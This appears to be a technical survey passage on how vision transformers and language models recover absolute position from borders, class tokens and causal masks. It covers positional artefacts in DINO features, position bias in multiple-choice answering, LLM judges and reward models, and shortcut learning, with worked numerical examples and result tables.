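The learned encoding gives the network absolute position explicitly. RoPE gives it the offset between two patches, including the direction, and ALiBi gives it only the distance. Relative encodings like these can still provide absolute position information, because attention combines the scores for all patches in the image, and which offsets occur depends on where a patch is. *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021) concluded that they cannot provide any, but this is true only of a single score between two patches.

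### How the border shows through a relative encoding

If all patches are identical, no relative encoding of this kind can reveal position. Every patch then has the same value v, and since the attention weights add up to 1, each output is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v = v,

whatever the weights are. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, proved that identical tokens therefore stay identical through a whole transformer with relative encodings inside the softmax, the step that makes the weights add up to 1. The same reasoning applies to RoPE, which also changes only the weights. A zero-padded convolution behaves differently on a uniform image because its sum shrinks at the edge. Attention divides by the total weight, which hides the missing neighbours.

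One different token is enough to change this. Suppose a row of five identical patches all have the value 0 and the class token has the value 1. Each patch's output is then the share of its attention that goes to the class token. The class token's score is 0 for every patch, so the outputs can differ only because of the scores between patches. The table compares three encodings. The first is ALiBi with a penalty that halves the weight with every step. The second uses the same penalty, but distances wrap around from one end of the row to the other. The third is RoPE with 30° per patch, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (0, 1), which make it favour patches to the left.

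| Encoding | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | .340 | .296 | .286 | .296 | .340 |
| ALiBi, wrapped | .286 | .286 | .286 | .286 | .286 |
| RoPE | .262 | .198 | .142 | .107 | .090 |

With ALiBi, the middle patch has more close neighbours than the end patches, so less of its attention is left for the class token. That share indicates how far a patch is from the nearest end but not which end, as with the symmetric filters in a convolutional network. RoPE distinguishes left from right, so its values fall steadily along the row and could serve as a coordinate. In two dimensions, a corner patch has neighbours in only one quadrant, while a central patch has them in all four. Wrapping the distances removes the effect because every patch then has neighbours at the same set of distances.

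The class token can also serve as a fixed reference point. Many rotary models do not rotate it, which is equivalent to placing it at coordinate 0, so its attention score with a patch depends on the patch's own rotation angle. *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners* (2025) uses this to prove that such a model can reconstruct absolute position. If the class token's key equals the patch's query rotated by θr, their attention score is highest when the patch is at coordinate r, so an attention head can single out any coordinate.

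Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, tested both explanations on four rotary models, including DINOv3. They shuffled the patches' content to separate position from what the image showed, and trained probes to read each patch's row and column from the activations entering the fifth of twelve layers. The probes were 95–100% accurate for patches at the border but only 14–56% accurate at the centre, compared with 7% for guessing. Switching off all rotations reduced accuracy to chance. When patches were instead stopped from attending to the class and register tokens, accuracy was still 72–91% at the border but fell further at the centre.

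The border is therefore the main source of information about absolute position, but the extra tokens also contribute, especially in DINOv3, where blocking them reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting exact patch positions from 31.9% to 5.5%. Even without these tokens, the border could still affect the features, because the patches of a photograph differ from one another and can serve the same function as the different token in the example.

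### Where the network keeps position, and whether it uses it

A learned position encoding is added once, while RoPE is applied in every layer. Mannes and colleagues found that this difference changes how networks maintain information about position. In four models with learned encodings, they decomposed the activations into thousands of features, about 20 of which responded to particular bands of rows or columns. When they set these features to zero early in the network, the grid-like structure did not return in later layers. In the models with RoPE, they switched off the rotations in the first six layers and then restored them, and the later layers rebuilt 50–71% of the lost structure.

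Classification depended on these signals. Swapping the positional features between the same patch of two images lowered accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.7 percentage points, while swapping them between patches of the same image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. This larger drop doesn't show that the classifier relied on absolute location, because scrambling positions also destroys information about which patches are next to each other.

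How well a probe can read position from a model's features is weak evidence of how the model uses position. For example, in a model with both kinds of position encoding, removing the rotations raised the probe's accuracy at reading exact position from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.5% to 37.4%.

### Position in the features of DINO models

The DINO models are trained without labels. The network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same image. Other researchers use the resulting patch features for tasks such as outlining or matching objects, often without training the network further. Any position information in the features carries over to those tasks.

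In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how well features encode position, using 100 electron microscope images of materials such as powders and fibres, which look much the same everywhere. For each image, they trained a linear probe on about 2.5% of the patches to predict horizontal and vertical coordinates from the features, and tested it on the rest. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

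| Model | Encoding | Training | R², microscope images | R², random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | RoPE | without labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 | learned | without labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | learned | without labels | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet classifier | learned | with labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| EVA02 | RoPE | with labels | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| DINOv2 changed to ALiBi | ALiBi | fine-tuned on DINOv2's features | −0.06 | −0.91 |
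| DINOv3 changed to ALiBi | ALiBi | fine-tuned on DINOv3's features | −0.31 | −0.94 |

Some channels in the small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 were almost pure ramps, with values that rose from one side of the image to the other regardless of content. The models also encoded position in partly the same way across images. In a separate test, a probe trained on one microscope image scored 0.80 on other patches of that image, 0.59 on a different microscope image and 0.49 on a photograph of a texture.

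Models trained with labels may still encode position despite their low scores. In an image 700 pixels wide, 2.5% of DINOv2's patches is only about 60 training examples, compared with 384 feature channels. A probe trained on so few examples can find position only if position is a prominent part of the features. Mannes and colleagues probed earlier layers, pooled data from many images, and could read exact position almost perfectly in a ViT trained with labels.

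Pawlowsky and colleagues also trained a single attention layer to turn a fixed grid of random values into coordinates. It succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, but failed with ALiBi and with no encoding. They then replaced DINOv2's learned encoding with a version of ALiBi whose distances wrap around the image, and fine-tuned the network to reproduce the original DINOv2 features with the four most positional channels set to zero.

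The change reduced R² from 0.86 to −0.06. Setting the same four channels to zero in the unmodified DINOv2 only lowered it to 0.84, and a denoiser from *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024), an earlier attempt to remove such artefacts, lowered it to 0.80. The positional pattern returned when the fine-tuning was repeated with a fixed absolute encoding, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement. But the change combined a new type of encoding with wrapped distances, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The border argument suggests that the wrapping matters.

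The leaked position does more harm when the next model learns from little data. On a standard benchmark for outlining objects, a classifier trained on DINOv2's features scored 0.762 for overlap with the true regions. It scored 0.760 when the images were shifted and wrapped around at the edges, so it hardly used absolute position. The ALiBi version scored 0.769 in both cases. The gap between the two sets of features was much larger when the classifier learned from a few scribbled labels on five microscope images of a nickel alloy. After the first round of labels, it scored 0.29 with DINOv2's features and 0.57 with the ALiBi version's. With more labels, the best scores were 0.69 and 0.75. Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute the early gap to position, because a few labels in scattered places can easily make location look informative.

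On an image of 1,500 by 1,500 pixels, the ALiBi version used 765 MB of memory instead of 240 MB, because it stores the distance between every pair of patches. When large images contained large objects, its features also reflected local colour and texture more than the object as a whole.

### Patches that match by coordinate

Position information in a model's features can interfere with tasks that have nothing to do with position. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) used DINOv3 to outline an object in a target image, given a marked example in another image. It measured the similarity between the feature of a marked object or point in the example image and every patch of the target image. Similarity was high for patches showing the right kind of object, but also for patches at the same coordinates as the marked example, whatever they showed. These false matches were most common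 in plain backgrounds, where there was little content to outweigh position.

The pattern was much weaker in DINOv2. The table shows how the pattern affects performance on SPair-71k, a benchmark for matching corresponding points on objects, such as the same body part on two animals. The figures are the percentages of points matched within three distance limits, before and after a correction that removes positional components from the features.

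| Model | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.10 | Limit 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 34.4 → 34.7 | 50.5 → 50.8 | 66.8 → 67.1 |
| DINOv3, small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| DINOv3, base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| DINOv3, large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 66.4 → 68.6 |

At the middle limit, the correction reduced the gap by which the base model trailed DINOv2 from 5.5 points to 0.8. The base model gained the most, so the gain did not grow steadily with model size.

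DINOv2 still has some positional bias. In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) sorted DINOv2's patch features from a large photo collection into 65,000 clusters and found many clusters whose patches came from nearly the same place in every image. Its high R² also shows that position is easy to read from its features. The results probably differ because a probe can pick out a few positional channels and ignore the rest, while a similarity score adds up all channels, so position affects the score strongly only if it makes up a large part of the feature.

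### Why DINOv3 shows the stronger effect

*DINOv3* (2025) introduced its rotary encoding together with a technique meant to avoid positional artefacts. During training, the technique multiplies all patch coordinates by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, according to *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (2025), which also uses it. This changes how far apart patches appear to be. But because the coordinates run from −1 to 1, the left edge stays on the left and the centre stays at 0. An edge patch also still has neighbours on only one side, so it is not surprising that absolute position remains available.

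Pawlowsky and colleagues found that individual channels became less positional in DINOv2's later layers but more positional in DINOv3's. They attribute this to RoPE acting again in every layer. *AutoRASOR* (2026) reports the same trend for DINOv3 on 45 microscope images.

Something about DINOv3's training or design other than RoPE must strengthen or preserve positional structure, because other models that use RoPE show less of it. EVA02 uses RoPE but scored only 0.09 on the probe. Mannes and colleagues measured how closely the similarity between patches followed their distance on the grid, again with shuffled content. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.85 for DINOv3 and between 0.36 and 0.43 for three RoPE models trained with labels.

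Cuttano and colleagues found that DINOv3 has the stronger positional bias, and they suspect Gram anchoring is the cause. This part of DINOv3's training keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. If nearby patches were already similar because of their positions, Gram anchoring could preserve that similarity. The researchers also mention the change of encoding as a possible cause. They did not test their suspicion by training versions with and without Gram anchoring. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared variants of Gram anchoring and found that the effects on matching depended on model size and on the earlier network used as a reference. Changes in matching do not show whether positional bias changed, so the conjecture remains open.

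### Removing positional directions from the features

The correction in *INSID3* needs no training. It begins by passing an image of random noise through DINOv3. Such an image contains no objects, so position should account for much of the structure in its features. These form a matrix F₀ with one row per patch and one column per channel, which singular value decomposition splits into

F₀ = UΣVᵀ.

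The columns of V are directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly the noise features extend along them. The method collects the first 500 in a matrix B and removes them from the features F of any other image:

F′ = F(I − BBᵀ).

If features had only two channels and the positional direction were (1, 0), this would turn the feature (5, 2) into (0, 2). The matrix B is computed once and works for all later images.

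In the large model, the correction removes 500 of 1,024 directions, which could easily discard useful content too. Cuttano and colleagues found little sign of this in matching tasks. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, overlap with the true regions rose from 54.5% to 57.6%, and using ten simple images instead of one noise image made almost no difference. They also compared the original and corrected features after compressing each set to its 32 main directions. At the middle distance limit, the corrected features matched 7.8 percentage points more keypoints than the original ones, whereas the gain without compression was 2.8 points. This suggests that position had been taking up many of the main directions.

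*DINO-KNN* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2026) used the correction in a simpler method that labels each patch by a vote among the most similar patches in the example images. With one example image, the correction raised average overlap from 35.2% to 37.8% across eight datasets. The gain was 4.0 points on natural images but only 1.2 on medical ones.

*Franca* uses a more selective correction. It trains a linear layer to predict each patch's coordinates, removes from the features the two directions the layer uses, and repeats the process. Eight rounds remove at most 16 directions, but the correction can miss positional information that is encoded nonlinearly.

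The noise-based correction has a similar limit. It removes fixed directions, so it may miss positional information that is encoded differently depending on what a patch shows. Cuttano and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show all positional bias is gone. They still use the original features to group patches within a single image, where spatial structure helps. Because the correction comes after the last layer, it cannot undo any effect that position had on how earlier layers processed the image.

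## How do language models infer position, and do they choose answers by it?

A language model can infer a token's position from the causal mask, which determines how many tokens each token can attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens, including itself. Even a model without positional encodings can therefore represent absolute position. Position can also influence which answer a model chooses. Models trained to answer questions from passages where the answer was always in the first sentence mostly failed when the answer came later. Several models released in 2025 and 2026 still favour an option or a candidate answer because of its place in a list.

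### Counting tokens through the causal mask

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can see. The first token, perhaps a marker for the start of the text, has the value 1, and all others have the value 0. At position k the head averages one 1 and k − 1 zeros, so its output is 1/k.

| Position k | Output at k | Output at k + 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
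| 100 | 0.01 | 0.009901 | 0.000099 |

The difference between neighbouring positions is

1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1)),

which is roughly 1/k² when k is large. At position 100 it is about 500 times smaller than at position 4, so positions late in a text are much harder to tell apart.

Without the mask, every token in a text of n tokens would average over all n, and the output would be 1/n everywhere. The tokens' values must also differ, because otherwise every average would be the same, just as identical patches stay identical in a vision transformer with a relative encoding.

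Kazemnejad and colleagues proved in 2023 that the first attention layer of a model without positional encodings can reconstruct position exactly. Later layers can then imitate an absolute or relative encoding. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) recounts this proof, but found that such models develop position-dependent attention more slowly than models with rotary encoding and perform worse throughout training.

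### Models trained without positional encodings

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained two sets of models, varying only the positional encoding within each set. Models in the first set had 1.3 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token under a causal mask. Those in the second had no causal mask and learned to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Figures are comparable only within a column because the two columns come from different tasks.

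| Encoding | Next token, causal mask | Hidden tokens, no mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned absolute vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Leaving out the positional encoding made little difference to models with a causal mask, but the model without the mask failed when it had no encoding. Encodings still helped the masked models, especially the smaller ones. Compared with no encoding, ALiBi lowered perplexity by 2.21 points at 125 million parameters and by 0.59 at 1.3 billion.

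Haviv and colleagues tested whether the masked models had recovered absolute position by training a probe on each layer to predict a token's index from 0 to 1023. In the model without encodings, the first layer's probe did no better than chance. Within four layers the probes could estimate position, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as those on the model with learned absolute vectors. They were less accurate further into the text, as the 1/k² rule predicts.

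The researchers also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token. The model's average loss in predicting the chosen token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends heavily on order. As with scrambled image patches, this test cannot distinguish between the use of absolute position and the use of relative order.

### Shrinking variance and similar neighbours

The 1/k example relies on a distinctive first token. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) showed that position can emerge without one. Even when a network had random, frozen weights and received random vectors as input, a probe could estimate each token's position, and its estimates were more accurate when the network had more layers.

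Their explanation is that averages of more random numbers vary less. In an untrained network, attention is almost uniform, so the output at position m is close to an average of m random vectors. If the vectors have d entries and the random weights have standard deviation σ, each entry of the output has variance

d²σ⁴ / m.

With 768 entries and a standard deviation of 0.02, the variance is about 0.094 at position 1, 0.024 at position 4 and 0.0009 at position 100. The network adds the attention output to the token's own vector, and a later step rescales each token's vector to a standard overall variance. Chi and colleagues showed that the variances of individual entries generally still depend on the position m after this rescaling.

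Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed a different signal, the similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens. Positions 4 and 5 average over almost the same set of tokens, whereas positions 4 and 16 share only a quarter of the later token's set. If the token vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, uniform attention gives positions j and k, with j before k, a cosine similarity of

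√(j / k).

The similarity is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, 0.82 for 4 and 6, and 0.5 for 4 and 16. It falls with distance, and a network could in principle use this to work out the order of the tokens.

Zuo and colleagues compared the two signals in six-layer networks trained on tasks that require position, such as reversing a string of digits. The similarity score is the share of comparisons in which the nearer of two earlier tokens is also the more similar one. The variance score measures how consistently the variances are ordered along the text. On both scores, a random pattern gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

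| Task | Similarity, layer 1 | Variance, layer 1 | Similarity, layer 6 | Variance, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Reversing digits | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Finding a digit | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Reporting a new order | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

In the first layer, variance was more orderly than similarity on three of the four tasks. By the last layer, variance had lost most of its order, while similarity had lost less. Chi and colleagues had likewise found that variance in a trained model followed their formula in the lowest layer but not in higher ones.

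In almost all layers, probes also predicted position best from a token's similarity to the last token. The comparison with variance is somewhat uneven. Every test sequence had 32 tokens, so similarity to the last token measured distance from a known endpoint, while variance was computed from the token's own vector alone.

The two studies' results for untrained networks also seem to conflict. Chi and colleagues' probe could read position from an untrained network's token vectors, but Zuo and colleagues' probe could not. The inputs may explain the difference, since Zuo and colleagues tested their probe on digits that were not in its training data, while Chi and colleagues drew random vectors from one distribution throughout.

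Both signals arise because each token averages over one more token than the one before it, and a network can use both. Zuo and colleagues doubt that even the two together fully explain how models infer position, because their models solved position-dependent tasks perfectly although neither signal predicted position perfectly.

### Absolute position alongside rotary encoding

Most open language models use rotary encoding, which gives attention only the distance between two tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that the causal mask also gives these models information about absolute position. Even if the score between two tokens depends only on their distance, the softmax divides it by a sum over all visible tokens, and that sum has more terms later in the text.

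Researchers measured whether absolute position explained variation in attention that the distance between tokens could not. In the most affected attention head, it explained an additional 5% of the variation for Llama-3.2-1B, 11% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 24% for Mistral-7B. Removing the attention mask cut the average effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size, though the researchers did not retrain the models without the mask. Almost all of the effect occurred in the first 25 tokens.

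Part of the remainder came from the first token. It attends only to itself, so its activations are the same in every text that begins with the same marker. Later tokens can use these activations as a fixed reference, which resembles the role of the class token in a vision transformer.

Such a leak is unlikely to explain why a model would favour the second of two essays, because that essay may begin hundreds of tokens into the prompt. The model can instead use the order of the essays relative to each other and to the question, which rotary encoding provides directly. Relative order is available even in hybrid models, where some layers have no position encoding. An earlier study found no absolute position in those layers, but *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) found that they receive relative position from other layers that mix nearby tokens.

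### When every answer is in the first sentence

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models would use position as a shortcut if the training data allowed it. The researchers used SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions whose answers are phrases in the passage. The models had to output the positions where the answer starts and ends. The researchers kept only the 28,263 of 87,599 training examples that had answers in the first sentence.

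They trained BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions and gets position from learned absolute vectors. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the predicted and correct answers, was 37.48% on the ordinary test set. Training on an equally large random sample of the training data gave 85.06%, so a lack of examples did not cause the low score. The table shows that the model still did well when the answer was in the first sentence.

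| Training of BERT | Answer in first sentence | Answer later | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 88.68 | 88.61 | 88.63 |
| First-sentence answers only | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Same, with randomised position indices | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Same, with correction for answer position | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

Shuffling the sentences of the training passages restored F1 to 81.90%, which confirms that the location of the answers caused the failure. The failure also occurred in XLNet, a transformer with a relative position encoding, which scored 45.27% after the same skewed training, compared with 88.32% after training on the random sample.

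The correction in the last row supplies the shortcut during training, so that the model has little to gain from learning it. If pᵢ is the model's probability that the answer starts at word i, training uses

p̂ᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(g sᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, and g is a learned weight that can vary between examples. The average weight was 7.42, which multiplies the odds of a word in the first sentence by about 1,700 relative to a word elsewhere. The extra term thus already selects the right sentence, and the model can reduce its error only by finding the right words within it. At test time, the term disappears and the model uses pᵢ alone. With g fixed at 1, the multiplier is only 2.7, which may be why that version reached just 42.24%.

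When Ko and colleagues applied the correction to the full data, F1 was only slightly lower than without it (88.44% versus 88.63%). The correction worked less well on news articles, where it raised the score after skewed training from 27.99% to 44.50%, still well below the 69.94% from training on the original data. The method also requires the designer to know that position is the shortcut.

Newer language models usually write their answers instead of pointing to a location. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the one document containing the answer at each of five positions among 20 documents. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points between positions for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end. An earlier model, GPT-3.5, had shown a drop in accuracy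 of more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

### The order of options in multiple choice

Li and colleagues also tested models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They put the correct answer under A for every question, then under B, then C, then D, and compared the four accuracies. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions.

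| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased, but there were exceptions. When the models answered directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap also varied by language. When GPT-5.2 answered step by step, its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune" to position bias, but their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models.

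Because the letters always ran from A to D, these gaps could reflect a preference for a letter as well as for a position. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work that identified the letters as one main cause. They are not the only cause, since models that wrote their own multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) put the correct answer first even more often when the options had no letters.

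A model's answer can also change with the order of the options even if the model favours no position. Hanna (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, therefore measured both how often individual answers changed and how unevenly performance was spread across positions, and found that the two measures can diverge. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of 1,037 questions from a law school admission test changed whether the answer was correct on 25–30% of questions for small models and 0.5–6.2% for frontier models. Gains and losses roughly balanced, so no position had a clear advantage.

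High accuracy can hide a position preference, because a model that nearly always identifies the right answer rarely needs to choose by position. *Bits or permutations?* reports that one study of four models could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The near-perfect LSAT results are therefore weak evidence of how the same models choose when no option is clearly right.

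### Models used as judges

Such cases are common when developers use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models judge pairs of answers in both orders. If the models had no preference for either position, the first answer would win half the time. The researchers report how far the first answer's share of wins was from half, regardless of whether it was above or below.

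The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A value of 0.083 means that one of the two positions won about 58% of the time. The researchers had predicted values below 0.05 for three reasoning models, but only one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was below that, at 0.038. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when asked repeatedly, so repetition alone would not have revealed their bias.

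A model that scores low on one task may not score low on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in this study, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one. On the same task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs, and it chose whichever summary came second in 68 and whichever came first in 38.

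*LLMAdBench* (2026) had language models compare two versions of a response that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the versions changed about 30% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The researchers separately estimated each judge's overall preference for one position, which can be zero even when many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Only GPT-5.4's preference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both conditions tested. Norman and colleagues had found a much larger bias in GPT-5.4 than in Claude Opus 4.6, so the ranking of judges seems to depend on the task.

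The content of the answers can also determine whether order matters. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges declared a tie whenever the two answers were identical, but order affected their verdicts when only one answer contained what looked like citations. The paper concludes that the judges have no general position bias. Identical answers are a weak test of this, though, because a tie is the obvious verdict. The judges could still favor one position when choosing between different answers of similar quality.

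### Bias from the architecture and bias from the data

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a preference for early tokens from the causal mask. In the second layer, a token attends to tokens that already contain information from earlier ones. The first token therefore contributes to later tokens' representations both directly and through every token after it, and its share of the total contribution grows with each layer.

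The table shows this for three tokens with uniform attention. Each triple gives the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the final token's output. The last column adds a residual connection, which carries a token's previous vector past the attention layer and has the same weight as attention.

| Layers | Attention only | With residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33, .33, .33 | .17, .17, .67 |
| 2 | .61, .28, .11 | .32, .24, .44 |
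| 3 | .79, .18, .04 | .45, .25, .30 |

Wu and colleagues proved that, with attention alone, the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as layers are added. An encoding that penalises distance counteracts this. If each step back multiplies a token's weight by e⁻ᵐ, the most influential token after t layers is about t / (eᵐ − 1) steps back. For m = 0.5, that is about 3 steps after two layers and 15 after ten.

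Trained models concentrate on the first token less than the theorem predicts. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute this to residual connections, which preserve recent tokens. In the last row of the table, the middle token has the least influence, as it often does in real models. The researchers measured how strongly each layer mixes tokens and used this to predict the influence of each position in 30 combinations of models and texts. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match, the average error fell from 0.62 with attention alone to 0.09 with residual connections included. These results concern influence rather than accuracy, and the researchers leave the link between influence and lost answers in the middle of a text for future work.

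Wu and colleagues separated the effects of architecture and training data by training small networks to find a matching item among eight. Even when the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks did better on early items, and this bias grew with more layers. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. A network with only the causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end. The encoding therefore affected which positional skews in the data the network could learn.

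The bias Ko and colleagues found was clearly learned, because the same BERT model did well after training on a random sample. The causes are harder to separate in large language models, whose training data is mostly unknown. The mask's bias towards early tokens cannot by itself explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary so consistently. Examples in the prompt can also add a bias without changing the model, as Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 56.9 points shows.

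Models may also pass on a position bias through the data they generate. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that when writing multiple-choice questions, Llama models favoured A for the correct answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and almost all models used D too rarely. A model trained on such questions could learn that D is seldom right. Reward models, which score answers to train other models, may also pass on a position bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested, and all but one identified the correct answer more accurately when the question listed it first than last. Training with these scores would reward correct answers less reliably when they are listed last.

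## When will a network learn the place instead of the thing?

A network is likely to learn a location shortcut when three conditions hold: information about position reaches the part of the network that computes the answer, position predicts the correct answer or the reward in training, and position is easier to learn than the content the designer intended. Padding, flattened layers, positional encodings and causal masks often meet the first condition. The second depends on the training data. The third is the hardest to judge in advance because it depends on the architecture, the data and the training method together.

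If one condition fails, a network usually doesn't learn the shortcut. For example, the padded network that distinguished plus signs from circles met the first condition but not the second.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a rule based on position and a rule based on content both give the correct label for every training example. Both rules then have zero training error, and neither more examples of the same kind nor a test set from the same source will distinguish them. Only an example where the two rules give different answers could do that. A network's preference between them must therefore come from its architecture, its starting weights or the way training adjusts them.

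*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives an example of a network learning location instead of shape. It uses 4,000 images of stars and moons on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to tell them apart: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A network with three fully connected layers reached 100% accuracy in training, but its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, when the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network with global average pooling scored 100% in both cases.

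Which rule is easier to learn depends on the architecture. In a fully connected network, every pixel has its own weights, so a single layer can separate the training images by giving positive weights to pixels in the stars' two quarters and negative weights to the rest. To recognise a star by its shape, the network would have to learn separately what a star looks like at each location. A convolutional network can reuse one star detector everywhere, but it has to get location from the borders.

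Border effects can reveal position across a whole image, so Geirhos and colleagues' remark that a convolutional network cannot take this shortcut "by design" is too strong as a general claim. Their network had only three convolutional layers, and each cell of its last feature maps covered 29 by 29 pixels, so border effects could reach only a narrow band along the edges of the canvas. A deeper network might have had location information across the whole canvas.

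### A linear example

The simplest model that shows how training picks between two perfect features has one weight for each. Let p and c be +1 or −1, and suppose both equal the label y in every training example. The network receives position with strength 3 and content with strength 1, so its output is

ŷ = 3wₚp + w_c c.

Both weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error ½(ŷ − y)². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. The error is the same for both weights, and position's input is always three times as large, so wₚ grows three times as fast as w_c. The table shows this for a step size of 0.05 and an example with the label +1.

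| Step | wₚ | w_c | Contribution of position, 3wₚ | Contribution of content, w_c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.088 | 0.788 | 0.088 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The weights keep a ratio of 3:1, but the contributions to the output have a ratio of 9:1, because a feature's strength both speeds up the growth of its weight and multiplies that weight in the output. If position now indicates +1 and content −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows position.

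The training data alone do not determine this result, because any weights with 3wₚ + w_c = 1 fit the examples perfectly, including wₚ = 0 and w_c = 1, which do not use position. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The solution can also depend on the training method. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. This cancels the factor of 3, so both weights grow equally fast and end at 0.25. Position then contributes 0.75 and the other feature 0.25, a ratio of 3:1. The model relies less on position than it does with plain gradient descent, but still follows it when the two features conflict.

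### When the match is imperfect

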